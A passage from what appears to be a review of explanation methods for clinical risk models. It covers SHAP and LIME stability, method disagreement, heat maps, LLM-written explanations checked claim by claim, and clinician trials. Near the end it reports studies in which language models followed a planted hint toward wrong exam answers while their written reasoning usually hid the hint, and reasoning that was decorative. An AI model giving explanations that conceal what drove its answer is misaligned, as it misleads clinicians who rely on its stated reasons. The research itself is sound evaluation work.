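Patel compared changes in explanations with the noise in a study of American census records. A fixed model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel replaced each person's exact age with the middle of an age band, using six sets of bands, and compared the explanations for 120 people before and after. The credit given to age changed by more than the method's own noise for all six sets with SHAP, but for only two with LIME. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run, but its changes were also smaller than SHAP's as a share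 of the total credit. Without the noise measurement, LIME's random variation could have looked like an effect of the age bands.

The yes-or-no prediction changed for fewer than 6% of people, but for 45% to 94%, depending on the bands, the SHAP value for age changed substantially while the prediction stayed the same. The order of the facts barely changed, and the top three were nearly always the same. This suggests that a short ranked list may be safer to show on a clinical screen than exact SHAP values, although the results came from census records and a single model.

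Qureshi and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to every input in four clinical datasets and found that LIME's explanations changed more than SHAP's on all four. They warn that this noise ignores the range of values a living patient can have, and that it also altered the codes for categories. A code of 1 for "female" might become 1.01, which matches no category. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* cites a 2025 study of British lung cancer records in which both methods became less consistent as the outcome became rarer, which matters because many of the events hospitals want to predict are rare.

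An explanation can change suddenly and still be correct. For a patient with an earlier admission and creatinine just below the cut-off, the Shapley values are 10 for the admission and 0 for creatinine. Just above the cut-off, they are 13 and 7. The explanation changes suddenly because the score jumps from 22% to 32%, and a smoother explanation would hide this weakness in the model. The developer should therefore look for pairs of patients with similar scores but different reasons.

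### Comparing two methods

Developers often run two methods and hope that they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about this, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most judged agreement by the top few facts in each list. Krishna and colleagues turned this into a measure of overlap:

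overlap = number of facts in both top-k lists ÷ k

Here k is the length of the lists. Suppose a readmission model with 40 facts produces these top three reasons for one patient.

| Position | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier admission (raises risk) | Raised creatinine (raises risk) |
| 2 | Raised creatinine (raises risk) | Low sodium (raises risk) |
| 3 | Age (raises risk) | Earlier admission (lowers risk) |

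Two of the three facts are in both lists, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. Only creatinine has the same direction in both, so a stricter measure that also requires matching direction gives 0.33. No fact has the same position in both lists, so the score for order is 0. The developer can settle the most serious conflict by removing the earlier admission and rerunning the model. If the model's score falls, LIME has the direction wrong for this patient.

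Overlap also needs a comparison with chance. Two random lists of three from 40 facts would overlap by 0.075 on average, so 0.67 is high. In one of their main tests, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five facts out of only seven. Two random lists would overlap by 0.71 on average in that test, and never by less than 0.6.

One study compared six explanation methods on data about reoffending, credit, news articles and photographs. For news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. For photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP had an overlap of 0.95, but two other methods ranked single pixels in almost unrelated orders. Most of the data scientists asked how they resolved such conflicts said they used rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

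Recent studies find that explanation methods also disagree in medicine. Qureshi and colleagues measured how similarly LIME and SHAP ranked the top facts, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Average agreement was 0.66 for early signs of diabetes, 0.46 for Caesarean births, 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.08 for diabetic eye disease. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five methods on a language model that sorted medical abstracts. The best-matched pair, SHAP and LIME, had an average agreement of only 0.31. Agreement was higher when the model was more confident, so explanations may be least dependable for borderline patients, who have the greatest need for them.

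Two explanation methods can disagree without either being faulty. For the readmission patient, removal and Shapley values give different numbers, and both are right. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model either, since LIME and SHAP both depend on altered records and may be misled by the same ones. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them. This could produce simpler models that are easier to explain, but it also makes agreement less useful as a check. *AI-driven analysis by identifying risk factors of VL relapse* cites a better rule from Brankovic and colleagues, under which different methods should agree and changes to the inputs should also alter the output.

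### Planting a known shortcut

Unlike the tests so far, planting a shortcut in the training data gives the developer a known correct explanation to check against. The readmission team could add a meaningless field, "form version B", to a copy of the training data and set it to "yes" for nearly all the patients who returned and hardly any of the others. A model trained on this copy would rely heavily on the field. The team would confirm this by removing the field and checking that the scores change, and then see whether the explanations rank the field first.

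*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ran a similar test on pictures that each contained two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. The heat maps highlighted that object, even when they came from Guided Backpropagation, so that method can work when the label depends on a single distinct object.

Real shortcuts can be harder to see. Arun and colleagues mention that a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, gives away the diagnosis in an X-ray. A heat map might reveal the tube, but it would help much less if the network relied on the overall brightness of images from one machine, because no single region would stand out. A developer should plant several kinds of shortcut, including a faint one and one spread across many inputs, and report which of them the method found. Passing this test shows what the method can do on a specially trained copy, but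 the product may contain shortcuts nobody thought to plant.

### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

Researchers often judge heat maps by comparing them with radiologists' outlines of the disease. Arun and colleagues did this for their eight methods, using a score where 1 is a perfect match. They also scored a single average outline, which was the same for every patient.

| What marks the disease | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
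|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average outline for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, seven of the eight methods scored below an outline that did not depend on the patient. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists on 10 kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines and three others drew their own for comparison. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but for seven of the 10 findings its brightest point fell inside the reference outline significantly less often than the point chosen by the radiologists. Its overlap with the reference outline was worse than the radiologists' for five findings and better for two.

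The problem remains with newer scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 maps for a conventional network that reads three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the correct slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion.

These results are good evidence that clinicians should not use heat maps to locate disease, but much weaker evidence about the maps' fidelity to the model. If a network detects a collapsed lung from the chest tube, a faithful map highlights the tube and scores badly against the radiologist's outline, while an unfaithful map that highlights the lung scores well. The network that Saporta and colleagues tested recognised tubes and other devices very well (AUROC 0.969), yet the map's brightest point lay on the device in only 36% of images. The network may have used other clues, or the map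 may have misrepresented what the network used, and Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which.

A hospital that wants to know where the disease is should use a model trained to locate it, as Arun and colleagues advise. To find out what a classifier relied on, the developer can cover the highlighted region and see whether the prediction changes.

### Reporting a failed test

Published studies rarely give readers this kind of evidence. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that only 16 of the 169 studies it reviewed reported using an explanation method, and warns that using one does not show that its explanations are stable. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a review of imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation, found that studies reported faithfulness and stability inconsistently.

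If an explanation fails a test, the developer should report which test it was, how many patients it covered, how the records were altered, and how the result compared with a random explanation or with variation between runs. The report should also identify the patients most affected, because a good average can hide a group for whom the reasons are usually wrong.

The right response depends on which check fails. If a method's output stays the same when the model is scrambled, the developer should not display it. If reasons vary from run to run, the developer can use larger samples and then display only the facts that appear every time. When two methods conflict, the developer should publish both lists and the removal result that settled the conflict. A method that misses planted shortcuts may still be useful for other purposes, but the developer cannot cite its explanations as evidence that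 the model has no shortcuts.

For the removal test, an adequate report might read: "We changed the top-ranked input for 1,000 patients and reran the model. For 130 of them, the score moved less than when we changed a randomly chosen input. Most of these patients had several overlapping records of earlier admissions. The software now repeats this test before it displays a reason, and shows the score alone if the reason fails." Checking three reasons takes only a few extra runs per patient, so most hospitals could do this for every score.

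## Putting the reasons into words clinicians can read

Even when the computed reasons match the model, they are a table of numbers that someone has to turn into words. A short text leaves out part of what the model did, and a longer, more fluent one can add information the model never used.

### One patient at three lengths

For the readmission patient at 32%, the Shapley values were 13 points for the earlier admission and 7 for the raised creatinine. The hospital could put this in one line:

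> Readmission risk 32%, mainly because of a recent earlier admission.

It could use four lines:

> This patient's risk of unplanned readmission within 30 days is 32%, and follow-up is offered from 30%. The reasons for the score are an earlier admission on 3 May and raised creatinine (1.8 mg/dL on 9 June). With only one of these, the score would be below 30%. No inputs were missing or estimated, and none came from other hospitals. About 32 in 100 similar patients are readmitted (range 30 to 34). There are no test data for patients on dialysis.

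Or it could show the full record, including the log entries behind each value, the preparation rules, the whole risk table, the credits and their reference, and the results of every test of the explanation.

| Length | Reading time at four words a second | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 to 3 seconds | 7 of the 20 points, and everything about the data and the uncertainty |
| Four lines | 16 seconds | The size of each effect, the reference patient and the source of each value |
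| Full record | Many minutes | Time, and probably the one important entry among hundreds |

The one-line version is true, but it covers only 13 of the 20 points (65%), and the missing 35% affects whether follow-up is offered. A reader would assume that the earlier admission is enough for an offer, but a patient with that admission and normal creatinine scores only 22%, which is too low. If the laboratory later corrected the creatinine result, a reader of that line would not know that the offer depended on it.

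Short explanations are harder to write for larger models. In the readmission model that Caruana and colleagues built, the top six terms accounted for less than a third of one patient's score. An explanation that gives only two of 40 reasons should therefore include how much of the score they account for.

### What should survive shortening

The four-line version keeps the main reasons, any missing or estimated inputs, the uncertainty, and the patients nobody has tested the model on. Each could change what the clinician does next.

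Each reason also has to be worded as a statement about the model, not about causes. For example, "With only one of these, the score would be below 30%" is acceptable, but "Treating the kidneys would bring the risk below 30%" is not, because it makes a claim about the effect of treatment.

Missing inputs are common in hospital data. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) used data from 42,464 visits to predict which mental health patients would return to an emergency department within 30 days. The patient's exercise habits were unclear in 60% of visits and the home environment in 69%. For inputs with gaps this large, they added a separate marker for whether staff had documented anything, so that the model would not treat a blank as a recorded value. If nobody had asked a patient about exercise, an explanation that reads "exercise habits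 lowered the score" would be false.

The 95% range in the last line, 29.6% to 34.4%, comes from 1,500 past patients with both risk factors, of whom 480 returned. The lower end is just under the 30% threshold, so a clinician has some reason to treat this patient as borderline. The range covers only chance variation in the group's average, not changes in the hospital's patients since 2023 or errors in the data.

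The hospital can save space by printing some warnings only when they apply. "No test data for patients on dialysis" would appear only for patients on dialysis, and the line about missing inputs only when an input is missing. Together, these two changes would take 12 words out of the ordinary patient's text. The software then has to detect these cases reliably, because clinicians will assume that a warning they don't see doesn't apply.

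### Short text that opens onto detail

Many systems use a layered display, in which a short text leads to a longer one. The one-line version could sit beside the flag, with the four lines one click away and the full record behind a link. This fits the FDA's advice to avoid "information overload", but it resolves the conflict between a complete account and a readable one only if people click through.

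Clinicians often don't read what software shows them. In *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention*, a randomised trial in general practice, the software displayed 3,848 notifications and doctors opened 188 of them, or 5%. They accepted or dismissed the advice in 76 cases. Use was highest in the first month and then fell steadily. Some doctors opened nearly every notification, while others opened none. *State-of-the-art Dashboards on Clinical Indicator Data to Support Reflection on Practice* describes a dashboard about doctors' own prescribing that 28% of clinicians used at least once in nine months.

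Neither system explained a risk score, and a clinician who is worried about a patient may be more curious. Still, a hospital should expect most people to read only the first layer of an explanation. Suppose the software estimates missing creatinine values for 200 patients and puts the warning about each estimate behind a link. If clinicians open 5% of the links, they will miss the warning for about 190 patients.

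The warning therefore belongs on the first layer, along with anything else that could change the decision. The software can also open the four-line version automatically when an input is missing or the score is close to the threshold, as 32% is. If it did this for every patient, the longer text would become one more thing for clinicians to close.

### Templates and generated text

A template is a fixed sentence with gaps that software fills from the computed reasons and the log, such as "Reasons: [fact, value, date] and [fact, value, date]". The same inputs always produce the same words, so faults are easy to reproduce. If the template is small, the team can read every possible sentence before release. However, templates cannot connect the score to the doctors' notes, and clinicians may stop reading a sentence they have seen many times.

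Language models write more naturally. Ahmed and colleagues gave one the Shapley values, the individual patient's details and figures for the whole patient group, and had it write an explanation for clinicians. *How good is my story?* (2024) cites a pilot study in which participants preferred such narratives to plots of Shapley values on a range of measures.

A fluent explanation can contain errors about the table it describes. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) studied texts about 100 predictions from five datasets, two of them medical (diabetes and stroke). The language model received the table of Shapley values and had to describe the four most important facts. In 31 of the 100 texts, it got the order, direction or value of at least one fact wrong. He and Martens had chosen the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement. In the stroke texts,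 about 6% of the facts had the wrong direction, meaning that the text described something that lowered the score as raising it, or the reverse.

They then added a checking loop. A language model extracts the order, direction and value of each fact from the text, ordinary code compares these with the table, and the writing model corrects the mistakes. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of faulty texts fell from 30 to 3. In versions with another agent to improve the text's flow, the order of the reasons became less accurate on four of the five datasets. The check also accepts a vague word such as "many" in place of a number, so a model could pass by leaving out the values a clinician needs to spot an error like the creatinine of 88 mg/dL.

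*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) raises the possibility that language models reverse effects that seem "counterintuitive". In the pneumonia model, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. A language model that changed this to "asthma raised the risk" would produce a sensible sentence but conceal the pneumonia model's most dangerous fault. The paper also notes that when developers leave a characteristic such as sex out of the training data, any mention of it in the explanation comes from the language model alone.

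Some teams combine the two approaches. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) explained predictions of death among heart failure patients in intensive care. Code wrote the lists of reasons and patient values, and a language model added clinical background and a summary. In some runs, one small model still stated that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, when the input showed that the patient was not. A larger model was more reliable, but its sample text describes low oxygen as "likely due to pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs). A reader could easily mistake this medical interpretation for one of the prediction model's reasons.

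*Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* is stricter. Its language model receives only the predicted probabilities and Shapley values, with instructions not to add diagnoses, treatment advice or causal claims. Such limits help, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that their models' output violated the prompt's rules several times. A template seems better for the line beside the score, since generated text can do little to improve the style of ten words. Generated text is more useful in the longer layers, provided it is checked.

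### Checking the text claim by claim

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents software that checks generated text against a patient's record. The software splits the text into single claims and searches the record for relevant facts. A language model then marks each claim as supported, not supported or not addressed. In a worked example, the record supported 27 of the 30 claims in a hospital summary, did not support two and did not address one. One unsupported claim was that doctors had put the patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but they had done it for a procedure.

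An explanation of a prediction needs checking against the computed reasons as well:

1. Save the computed reasons and the patient's data before anyone writes the text.
2. Split the text into single claims.
3. Compare claims about the score with the computed reasons, and claims about the patient with the record.
4. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed.
5. Report the share of claims supported and the share of the prediction covered.

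The last figure is:

coverage = credits of the facts that the text names with the right direction ÷ credits of all the facts

Both sums use absolute values. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose prediction is 15% when the average is 10%, with credits of +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication. A text that names only age and blood pressure covers 6 of 7 points, or 86%. Dividing by the net difference of 5 points would give an impossible 120%.

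Suppose a language model writes this about the readmission patient: "The predicted risk is 32%. The main reason is a recent earlier admission, on 3 May, for pneumonia. The patient lives alone."

| Claim | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted risk is 32% | The model's output is 32% | Supported |
| A recent earlier admission is the main reason | It has 13 points and creatinine has 7 | Supported |
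| That admission was on 3 May | The register has the same date | Supported |
| It was for pneumonia | The register gives heart failure | Contradicted |
| The patient lives alone | No entry in the record, and not an input to the model | Not addressed |

Three of the five claims pass, so 60% are supported, and the text covers 65% of the prediction. If the software deletes the two bad claims, support rises to 100% but coverage stays at 65%. Adding "creatinine was also raised" then brings coverage to 100% too. A text that gave only the patient's correct age and discharge date would have 100% support and 0% coverage. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect omissions, so the coverage figure is also needed.

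The two comparisons catch different errors. Only the comparison with the record would reveal the misread unit in the creatinine result. The sentence that attributes the 32% mainly to poor kidney function can be found wrong only by comparing it with the credits.

Automatic checkers make mistakes too. Chung and colleagues tested theirs on 13,290 statements about 100 patients, using verdicts from 25 clinicians as the reference. On summaries written by a language model, the software agreed with the reference for 88.8% of single claims, about as often as clinicians agreed with each other (88.5%). But most of those claims were true and easy to judge. When at least one clinician marked a claim as not supported, the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. The checker also treats the record as correct, so it can accept a false claim that matches an old mistake in the notes.

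Published coverage figures depend on what the researchers counted. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report 94% coverage, but they left out small credits and credits for inputs with no plain meaning, so their texts probably cover less than 94% of the whole prediction. The texts scored 72% on a stricter measure that required the name, value and direction of each fact to be right.

A high percentage can also hide a serious error, since a text with 29 correct claims and one invented drug scores 97%. A hospital should list the failed claims as well as count them, and use the template instead if the record or the credits contradict anything in the text.

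### Better medicine, no closer to the model

*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) shows what can happen when a language model explains a prediction without seeing the computed reasons. The study used public data on 2,353 intensive care stays, of which 191 (8.1%) ended in death in hospital. Its boosted-tree model predicted death from the first 24 hours of data, with an AUROC of 0.855 on 471 test stays.

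Researchers compared two ways of writing explanations for 38 test stays, chosen to span low, intermediate and high risk. In the first, a language model received the patient's data and the predicted risk in a single prompt. In the second, it used the same information in four steps: interpreting the data, applying clinical guidelines, weighing the possible diagnoses and writing the final text. Both used the same small model, a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

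Zhu and colleagues removed one single-prompt text because it referred to the patient's actual outcome. The results are based on only the 14 remaining cases that had Shapley values for comparison. The brackets give 95% ranges.

| Measure | Single prompt | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the model's top three facts (0 to 1) | 0.171 (0.075–0.279) | 0.077 (0.018–0.143) |
| Text agrees with the prediction's direction | 13 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
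| Use of guidelines (0 to 1) | 0.143 (0.071–0.238) | 0.762 (0.571–0.929) |
| Use of the patient's own values (0 to 1) | 0.143 (0.029–0.300) | 0.236 (0.093–0.407) |
| Plausibility (0 to 1) | 0.671 (0.571–0.764) | 0.700 (0.557–0.843) |

Overlap here is the number of facts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of three facts that share one fact score 0.2, and both systems averaged less than that. Half of the single-prompt texts included none of the model's top three facts.

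The four-step system used guidelines far more, and the gap is too wide to be due to chance. It overlapped less with the model, but the true difference could be small, since there were 14 cases and the ranges overlap. The difference in plausibility is negligible. All these figures come from automatic scoring, without clinicians. A larger language model might have done better.

The result makes sense because neither system had the Shapley values, so each had to guess why the trees had given that risk. Applying guidelines improves the guess about what is wrong with the patient, which is a different question. The trees relied most on age, oxygen level, a kidney marker called blood urea nitrogen, lactate and breathing rate. Following a guideline may lead a system to focus on other signs that are medically important but that the trees barely used for this patient.

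Grounding an explanation in guidelines is therefore evidence that it is plausible, and it can mislead the clinician when the model is wrong. If the trees had scored a patient highly because of a data error, a text built from guidelines would still give a credible medical reason for the score. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* argues that explanations in medicine have to be faithful, while plausibility is important but not indispensable. The guideline text could still be useful under its own heading, such as "Clinical background", separate from "Why the model gave this score".

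One remedy is to give the language model the Shapley values. *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk* tested this with GPT-4o on 120 intensive care patients. Adding the predicted risk and the Shapley values raised the rated quality of the text from 72.3 to 77.6 with one style of prompt, and by less than two points with two others. Changing the prompt made a much larger difference, with scores from 68 to 89 on the same patient data. The claim check is still necessary, because these ratings measure the quality of the text, and the errors that He and Martens counted came from a model that had the right table.

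Zhu and colleagues also want the text to show when data are missing, because a language model's explanation may otherwise sound more certain than the evidence allows. Lactate was missing for 82% of the test stays and temperature for 93%.

### When the language model makes the prediction

Some systems use a language model to make the prediction as well as explain it, without a separate prediction model. In 2025, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predicting Postoperative Acute Kidney Injury* had language models read a description of an elderly surgical patient, describe the risk factors in prose and predict whether the patient would develop acute kidney injury. The paper presents this prose as the explanation. It is easy to read, but there is no table of how much each factor contributed to the prediction to check it against.

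The remaining option is to change the input. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) does this to test whether the concepts that most affect a language model's answer are the ones its explanation mentions. Two studies from 2026 apply related tests to medical questions.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model listed its reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. When the researchers blanked out one quotation and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. On its own, this is weak evidence that the models did not rely on the words they quoted, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis and a model could use all of them.

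Their other main experiment is more convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. They added a line to each question stating that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' almost never did. When the explanation left out the hint, the reader got a medical argument for a wrong answer and could not tell that the hint had led to it. A referral letter that suggests the wrong diagnosis might have a similar effect, though the study did not test this.

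Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They changed clinically meaningful details, such as "mild" to "severe" or "reports fever" to "does not report fever". For the 11 models whose reasoning they could examine, 72.9% of these edits changed neither the written reasoning nor the answer. In one case they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", and the model still explained how to prevent the acute form.

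The problem is that the reasoning rarely mentioned the new detail, not that the answers stayed the same. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Because a model might take account of a detail without repeating it, Xu and colleagues ran two more tests. Accuracy stayed about the same when they deleted or corrupted steps in the reasoning, and when they asked for the answer with no reasoning at all.

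They call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They reserve "unfaithful" for reasoning that also misdescribes what did drive the answer, which their tests do not establish. Decorative text could still help a doctor check an answer. The 11 models were fairly small, and all the questions were multiple choice. The reasoning may matter more on harder problems, where a model needs the written steps to reach the answer. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the percentages may have changed.

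Readers may gain confidence from written explanations without gaining much understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer non-medical follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

For a risk score, a hospital can avoid most of this difficulty by making the prediction with a model whose reasons it can compute and using the language model only to word them. If the language model makes the prediction, each stated reason should first pass the removal test. For the earlier admission, this means deleting every mention of it from the notes and running the model again several times.

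## Testing explanations with clinicians

A reason can be true of the model and clearly worded, yet leave clinicians' decisions unchanged or make them worse. To measure its effect, researchers have to compare the decisions clinicians make with and without it.

### An early test with biased software

Many people hope that explanations will work as a safety check, because a clinician who sees that a prediction depends on something irrelevant will overrule it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with deliberately biased models. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

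The clinicians judged two cases without software, to set a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a biased one. Some clinicians also saw images explaining the predictions. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians saw these explanations and 231 did not.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73% |
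|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction alone | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, prediction and explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction alone | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and explanation | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard ones raised it. Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, a difference that could be due to chance. The loss measures automation bias, which is the FDA's reason for regulating software for urgent decisions. These clinicians were usually right on their own, so they probably followed the software in cases they would otherwise have judged correctly.

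The experiment ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and tested one kind of explanation on written cases. A sentence naming the irrelevant fact might have warned more clinicians than an image did.

### Designing a test that can show a benefit

The hospital in the readmission example could test its own explanation in a similar way. Clinicians would decide whether to offer extra follow-up under three conditions: with the patient's record only, with the record and the score, and with the record, the score and the reasons.

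A study without a score-only condition can't show whether the prediction or the explanation made the difference. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* illustrates the problem. Its 121 participants detected only 10% of infected patients with a standard clinical rule, but 60% to 62% with the software's advice. The result was the same whether they saw which facts had contributed to the prediction, similar examples, or only how well the model performs in general. The improvement described in the title was therefore just as large for participants who saw no reasons for the individual prediction.

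The hospital should assign clinicians to the conditions at random, or vary the order if every clinician works under all three. If everyone sees the explanations last, some of the improvement may come from practice.

Some of the advice in the test also has to be wrong. Wrong risk scores have to be planned, because a patient staying well does not prove that a score of 32% was wrong. The hospital can plant errors of the kind found in real records, such as the misread creatinine unit that raises a score from 22% to 32%, or the missing admission at another hospital that lowers a score from 32% to 16%. Because the researchers know the correct score in both cases, they can see whether the reasons help clinicians notice the error.

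An invented example shows why it matters to include cases where the software is wrong. Clinicians make decisions for 100 patients, and the software's advice is right for 80 and wrong for 20. When they see only the software's score, they follow right advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time. Adding an explanation makes all the advice more persuasive, so these figures rise to 95% and 70%.

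| Right decisions | Score alone | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice is right (80 patients) | 72 | 76 |
| When the advice is wrong (20 patients) | 12 | 6 |
| All 100 patients | 84 | 82 |

A study that used only the 80 correct predictions would report that the explanation raised clinicians' accuracy from 90% to 95%. In practice, the explanation would lower their accuracy from 84% to 82%, and they would catch half as many of the software's errors.

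The total number of right decisions can also mislead. If the advice were right for 95 patients in 100, the same explanation would add about three right decisions, even though clinicians would still catch only half as many errors. Researchers should therefore report results for right and wrong advice separately.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Clinicians can fail to rely appropriately on a model by following its wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting its correct advice (under-reliance). In the invented example, the explanation increases over-reliance from 8 patients to 14 and reduces under-reliance from 8 to 4.

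These counts do not show whether the software influenced anyone, because a clinician may have reached the same decision without it. Researchers can find out by asking clinicians for a judgement before and after they see the advice. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) did this for estimates of gestational age (how far a pregnancy has advanced). They compared the clinician's estimates before (p₁) and after (p₂) seeing the advice with the model's estimate (m) and the true age (y).

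- The clinician relied on the model if |p₂ − m| < |p₁ − m|, so that the estimate moved closer to the model's.
- The model was better if |m − y| < |p₁ − y|, so that it was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate.

Reliance is appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model when it was better, or did not move towards it when it was not. Moving towards a model that was not better is over-reliance, and failing to move towards one that was better is under-reliance.

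Suppose the true age is 200 days and the model's estimate is 205. A clinician who first says 220 and then 210 has relied on the model appropriately. A colleague who moves from 202 to 204 has over-relied, although the estimate is only two days worse. The measure counts the direction of each change and ignores its size, so Nicolson and colleagues also report the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ (p₁ − m)

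This is 0 if the clinician ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt the model's estimate. For the move from 220 to 210 it is 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67.

Clinicians can achieve a high rate of appropriate reliance without good judgement. If the model is better than a clinician on 80% of images, a clinician who always moves towards its answer will score 80% without judging when to trust it. Researchers should report this baseline next to the clinicians' actual rate.

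### How much explanations added to predictions

Three experiments measured clinicians' performance with no software, with predictions, and with predictions and explanations. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to each judge 65 ultrasound images of the foetus's head per stage. In a 2024 experiment by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours from 25 brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), describes Jin's experiment. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses in 40 cases and compared those doses with the ones chosen by three specialists.

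| Task and measure | No software | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestational age, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Brain tumour grade, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Insulin dose, average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

Clinicians performed best with explanations in all three experiments, but the improvement over seeing the prediction alone was always too small to rule out chance. In the gestational age and brain tumour experiments, more than four-fifths of the total gain came from the prediction, while in the insulin experiment about half came from the explanation. Clinicians always saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to their better performance.

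### Gestational age and the differences between clinicians

The explanations in the gestational-age experiment showed parts of past images that resembled parts of the new one, with heat maps marking the regions. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the age on a chart, so none of the participants was an expert at judging age by eye. The model's average error was 9.4 days, much lower than the participants'.

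Six clinicians became more accurate with explanations, and four became less accurate. The changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Based on these ten changes, the 95% range for the average effect is about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the results are consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

One clinician agreed with the model on 97% of images when it gave only predictions. With explanations, agreement fell to 69% and the average error rose by 4.4 days. The clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". In this case, explanations that the clinician found unhelpful led them to make less use of good predictions.

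Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which could be due to chance. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, so automation bias was not the main problem. Explanations did not noticeably slow the clinicians, who spent 17 to 20 seconds on each image. Their confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, but their stated trust in the model did not. After the experiment, they were less comfortable with the idea of using such software at work.

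Nicolson and colleagues found that nothing they knew about the clinicians beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit from the explanations. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful had generally improved more, but there were exceptions. For example, the clinician whose accuracy fell most found it "interesting seeing visually how the AI concluded GA [gestational age]".

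### Brain scans and heat maps

The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose by 5.2 points when the software showed them predictions and by another 0.8 points when it added heat maps. The heat maps changed some decisions, but 31% of those changes were wrong.

Of the 34 studies that measured decisions, Ud Din and colleagues count 23, including this experiment, in which explanations had a positive effect. They cite the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although the predictions alone account for most of it. If they counted other studies the same way, 23 overstates how often explanations helped.

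### Insulin doses and faulty reasons

In the insulin experiment, accuracy clearly improved among junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience, but hardly changed among senior clinicians. Confidence rose in both groups. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average was 7.18 without software, 7.79 with the suggested dose, and 8.49 with both the dose and the explanation.

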